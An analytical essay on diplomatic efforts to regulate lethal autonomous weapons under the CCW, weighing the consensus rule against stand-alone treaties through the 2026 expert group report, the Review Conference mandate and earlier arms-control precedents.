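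Kmentt says little about whether consensus makes states keep rules, and the evidence from the CCW is mixed. India, a cautious military power, has not joined the separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but it says it has met its obligations under the CCW's weaker mines protocol, including by ending production of mines that detectors cannot find. Yet a veto over the making of a rule evidently does not ensure that a state will follow it in war. At the November 2023 meeting, the United Kingdom, speaking for 46 delegations, raised reports that Russia was violating its CCW obligations, particularly by using landmines in Ukraine. Russia condemned Ukraine's use of mines in return.

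### Rules without the states that build the weapons

The most serious objection to leaving Geneva is that a treaty binds only the countries that join it. Russia points out that the expert group includes "all key States" engaged in research and use of the technology. If those states stayed outside a new treaty, the treaty would mostly restrict countries with few such weapons. Any military power that did join would accept limits that its rivals had not.

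Kmentt acknowledges that mistrust makes many states reluctant to accept rules "that their competitors might ignore". His main answer, which is legal and moral, is that a government refusing rules until every state agrees to them is accepting, for itself or its adversaries, systems that it believes would violate humanitarian law. This is persuasive for the first tier of the two-tier approach. A state may not use an indiscriminate weapon merely because its enemy does, so prohibiting such weapons does not deprive it of anything it could lawfully have used.

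"Accepting" is too strong, though, because a government can reject a new treaty and still regard these systems as illegal. Ireland, which wants new rules, wrote in 2024 that systems unable to comply with humanitarian law are "de facto already prohibited". A treaty would add agreement on which systems those are, and Kmentt rightly says this clarity would help commanders and manufacturers.

His other answer is that weapons beyond human judgement and control offer a military advantage that is "unclear at best". That is plausible for a weapon nobody can predict, since it might strike its own side. It is much less convincing for the weapons in the second tier, which states would regulate and keep. Blanchard notes that autonomous weapons can in principle keep working after the enemy has cut the signal to the operator. Ireland wants people to be able to intervene and switch a weapon off, and under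 jamming that requirement could remove the advantage that makes autonomy attractive. The limits on place and time that Kmentt emphasises would reduce military advantage less, but a rival that ignored them could still search a larger area for longer.

Checking on that rival would be hard. Sauer explains that nobody can tell from the outside how far a weapon depends on human input, whereas inspectors under earlier arms control agreements could count tanks or missiles. A state could demonstrate a weapon with strict limits in peacetime, then lift them in war by changing the software. Some governments have proposed monitoring and investigations, but Russia called it "futile" to develop a universal mandatory mechanism even for the legal reviews states carry out on new weapons.

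The case for Geneva is also weaker because a treaty that Russia could veto would probably contain little verification, so Russia's neighbours would learn little from its signature about what its forces were doing. Geneva's defenders are right that a treaty would not bind military powers that stayed out of it, but they have not shown that consensus would produce obligations anyone could check.

Kmentt's remaining appeal is to long-term self-interest, warning that autonomous weapons may reach terrorists and other armed groups. This risk gives even military powers a reason to want controls, but not necessarily to restrict their own arsenals first.

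The governments with most to fear from an unequal treaty have become more cautious. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine all voted for Austria's resolution in committee in 2023, but abstained in the General Assembly in December 2024. The new consultations in New York may partly explain this. But Le Poidevin notes that European states have also been withdrawing from the landmine ban because of the Russian threat, so worry about rivals outside a treaty is already changing policy. Kmentt gives these governments a good reason to reject weapons that no one could use lawfully, but he does not explain how they would verify Russian restraint or what they should do if Russia ignored the limits on other autonomous weapons.

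## What the 2026 meetings and earlier treaties show

In 2026 the expert group finished its text and the Review Conference decided what to do with it. These meetings and the history of earlier weapons treaties provide evidence on whether consensus causes the delay, whether rules require the military powers' participation, and whether resolutions in New York help or harm the talks in Geneva.

### What the expert group agreed in September

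The group adopted its final report early on 5 September 2026. It includes a description of the weapons, after a decade in which delegations had failed to agree on one. The description covers combinations of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in. GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) had the same core and specified that a system still counts if a person only sets the parameters of its targets. A system does not count if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and when to attack it, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents.

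The text also lists measures for complying with international humanitarian law. States should use these weapons under responsible human command and set suitable limits on the types of target, the area and the duration. They should be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much.

Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text by insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version no longer mentions ethical considerations, the design and development of the weapons, or the need for them to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also covers only humanitarian law, while earlier drafts referred to international law more broadly, so Kmentt's complaint about police and border guards still applies. Dropping predictability is probably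 the most serious omission, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will attack can hardly judge whether the attack is lawful.

Austria's delegate told a preparatory meeting on 8 September that "a few delegations" had brought in many of the changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But some of the dispute was older. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records complaints in January that the draft left out some agreed wording on predictability, reliability and traceability. Ireland's delegate said the 5 June draft recognised the need for all three, so the chair had apparently restored the wording before the group removed it again.

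Delegates disagreed about what they had adopted. France's delegate found "clear prohibitions" in the report and thought it confirmed the two-tier approach. Brazil's delegate thought the language on prohibitions had become weaker, and Cuba's regretted that the two-tier approach was missing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said the report mostly restates general principles and gives little guidance to the people who develop and use these weapons.

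### The Review Conference in November

The preparatory committee had endorsed a provisional agenda for the Review Conference, but Russia blocked its adoption on the opening day, 16 November. WOZ's *Killerroboter* (2026) reports that Russia wanted to change the rules of procedure so that observers such as the European Union could not speak. From the second day the parties discussed autonomous weapons in informal sessions closed to the public. They never adopted the agenda or the rules of procedure, and they could not formally review how the convention was working. As in 2024, they still decided on the expert group's future despite the dispute.

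The main proposals differed over what the group should produce and how quickly. 日本時事新聞 sets out their terms:

| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 4 November | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states, 13 November | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
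| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose nature remains open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama joined Austria's proposal. The seven argued that states should settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions. The United States replied in effect that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding instrument because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification.

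Britain, France and Germany were not among the seven. In September, France's delegate said the new mandate could be for negotiations, but offered to work on any version that might win consensus. Germany's delegate wanted to deepen work on "a meaningful instrument" but did not ask for negotiations. Britain's delegate stressed the need to preserve the consensus the group had just reached. Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee responsible for the subject, wanted a mandate bold enough to achieve something and balanced enough to attract broad support.

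On the first evening, Reto Wollenmann, an adviser in the Swiss foreign ministry, showed a Peruvian colleague a possible compromise. States would open the way to negotiations now and decide later whether the result should be legally or politically binding. Wollenmann then approached the American and Russian representatives. The mandate the parties adopted early on 21 November leaves open whether the result will be legally binding, as he had suggested, but does not contain the word "negotiate".

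Under the mandate, as quoted by the Associated Press, the expert group is to "elaborate" an instrument. The 2023 mandate covered only elements of one. The group will examine how existing humanitarian law applies, which measures would help states comply, and whether the law needs further development. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will again decide by consensus, so a state that opposes a protocol can also block a recommendation to adopt one.

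### Whether consensus caused the delay

Campaigners attributed the outcome to the veto. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Austria's delegate had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", though she conceded that it could be viewed less favourably. Wollenmann had made a similar case before the decision, saying the talks were among the last on humanitarian law in which the United States, China and Russia still worked together. He valued this cooperation for its own sake. Brazil, one of the seven sponsors, also preferred a compromise to nothing. Its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, warned on the last day that delegates could not leave "with empty hands", as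 The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports.

The terms of the mandate partly support the hopeful reading. The United States had asked for five years of work on a non-binding instrument, but accepted two years and left open whether the instrument would be binding. Russia's delegate had said in September that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions, yet Russia let the group begin work on an instrument. However, both governments conceded little, since neither accepted a limit on any weapon or gave up its power to refuse one in 2028.

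A vote in New York three weeks earlier suggests what would have happened in Geneva without the veto. On 29 October the First Committee approved, with 163 states in favour, a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and China abstained. The same demand failed in Geneva. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of the consensus rule, because voting for a non-binding appeal commits a government to much less than negotiating a treaty does. Even so, a majority of the CCW's parties had said they were ready to negotiate, so the rule is the most direct explanation for their failure to get a negotiating mandate.

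The consensus rule does not explain everything, though. In September Panama's delegate suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had mentioned this option in a working paper, and 70 of the 128 parties had said they were ready to negotiate.

Such a conference would probably still need consensus to adopt the protocol, so governments may reasonably doubt that it is worth holding. They may also be willing to negotiate alongside the United States and Russia but not against their wishes. Either way, the majority could start negotiations without anyone's permission but has not, which supports Kmentt's remark that procedural barriers are excuses for political choices.

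### Treaties made without the military powers

Supporters of three earlier treaties left forums that worked by consensus. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their protocol on landmines but did not ban the weapons. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and they adopted the Mine Ban Treaty eleven months later, in September 1997. In February 2007 Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. That process produced a convention in fifteen months. The General Assembly decided in December 2016 to negotiate a nuclear ban treaty, which was adopted less than seven months later.

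By comparison, the CCW's parties have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. Human Rights Watch attributes the speed of the three processes to voting, clear deadlines, broad participation and a common purpose. The common purpose probably mattered a great deal, because the governments that joined those negotiations already wanted a ban and knew which weapons it should cover. A two-tier treaty on autonomous weapons would need much more detailed rules, because states intend to keep many of the weapons. It would probably take longer even with voting.

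The drawback of leaving the consensus forums was that the main military powers stayed out of the resulting treaties. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the one on cluster munitions, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. The treaties still bind their members, who have destroyed millions of mines, but they did not stop the United States from sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023.

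In a statement on cluster munitions, Austria (2025) noted that Lithuania had become the first state to withdraw from the Convention on Cluster Munitions and that several states had withdrawn from the landmine treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty, and all five border Russia, which never joined it. Their withdrawals are the strongest evidence for defenders of the Geneva talks, because these governments gave up a weapon, came to fear a neighbour that had kept it, and changed their minds. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia could face the same problem, at least over weapons that states regard as useful and lawful.

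The withdrawals do not show that a consensus treaty would protect those countries any better. All five remain bound by the CCW's weaker mines protocol, which Russia has also joined. That did not reassure them enough to keep their own ban, and many states have accused Russia of breaking the protocol in Ukraine.

### What the CCW has achieved by consensus

The CCW's best precedent is the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, a pre-emptive ban that 111 states had joined by May 2026. The 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war shows that the parties can also agree to open negotiations. Norway's delegate said in September that the mandates for that protocol had provided for expert meetings alongside the negotiations, and suggested the same for autonomous weapons. China, Russia and the United States have joined both protocols, but none has joined the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions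 or nuclear weapons.

But the military powers had little to lose in either case. The laser protocol bans only weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to aim and measure distance. The protocol on explosive remnants mainly requires states to clear or help clear unexploded munitions after the fighting, and bans no weapon. Autonomous weapons are a much harder case. Russia's delegate spoke in September of their "big advantages", and American officials argue that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. The two protocols are therefore weak evidence that consensus can make the major powers restrict a weapon they want.

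The attempt to regulate cluster munitions in the CCW failed in 2011, three years after the separate convention was adopted. The United States and other states outside that convention supported a draft protocol that would have banned only munitions made before 1980. Dozens of governments that wanted a stricter rule, including Austria's, vetoed the draft because it would have given legal cover to newer weapons that they had already banned.

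The failure complicates Kmentt's criticism of consensus because his own country benefited from the rule. It also shows how a treaty made elsewhere can make agreement in Geneva harder. States that had won a full ban had good reason to reject a weaker protocol, even though it would have applied to large stockpiles outside their convention. If supporters of rules on autonomous weapons negotiated their own treaty, they might later find it just as hard to accept a compromise with Russia or the United States.

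### From 42 states to 76

Austria's resolutions have stopped well short of launching a rival treaty, and support for negotiations in Geneva has grown while the General Assembly has discussed autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) documents this growth. In September 2025 Brazil read out a joint statement in which 42 states said the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. That November, 44 states submitted the statement as a working paper to the parties' annual meeting. Reaching Critical Will lists France and Germany among the states that endorsed the paper, and reports that the meeting lasted only 31 minutes.

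By the end of 2025, 46 states had declared their support across the two documents. Another 26 did so in March 2026, individually or through groups, and four more did so at the September session by joining an updated statement. Of these 76 states, 70 are parties to the CCW.

Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, includes states in its count that spoke only through a group. The African Group made a joint statement in March, so some of the increase came from a regional position rather than separate decisions by individual governments. Some of the 76 states have not explicitly supported a binding instrument. All of them endorsed versions of the text from before the final cuts, although many delegates said afterwards that what remained was still enough to begin negotiations.

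The Assembly's resolutions may have contributed. The New York consultations in May 2025 came four months before the first joint statement, and the December 2025 resolution came three months before the largest increase. The Assembly also gave governments that rarely speak in Geneva a reason to form a position.

The timing fits other explanations at least as well. The rolling text was becoming more complete, the group's mandate was about to end, and Brazil was collecting signatures. The Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC made a joint appeal for negotiations in August 2026. Support in the Assembly had hardly changed since 2023, so a growing majority there cannot explain the rise in Geneva. The resolutions probably helped keep attention on the subject, but the rolling text and the states that organised support for it seem to explain most of the rise.

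There is even less evidence that the resolutions did harm. Russia's delegate repeated in September that discussing these weapons in other forums would be counterproductive, and India's warned against parallel mandates. But both governments had just joined the consensus on the expert group's report, after almost three years of resolutions in New York. The United States voted for Austria's resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and against them in 2025 and 2026. However, the 2025 resolution created no new meetings in New York and looked ahead to negotiations in Geneva, and in its November 2026 paper the United States rejected a binding instrument on its merits. It would probably have opposed a protocol in Geneva even if the Assembly had never discussed one.
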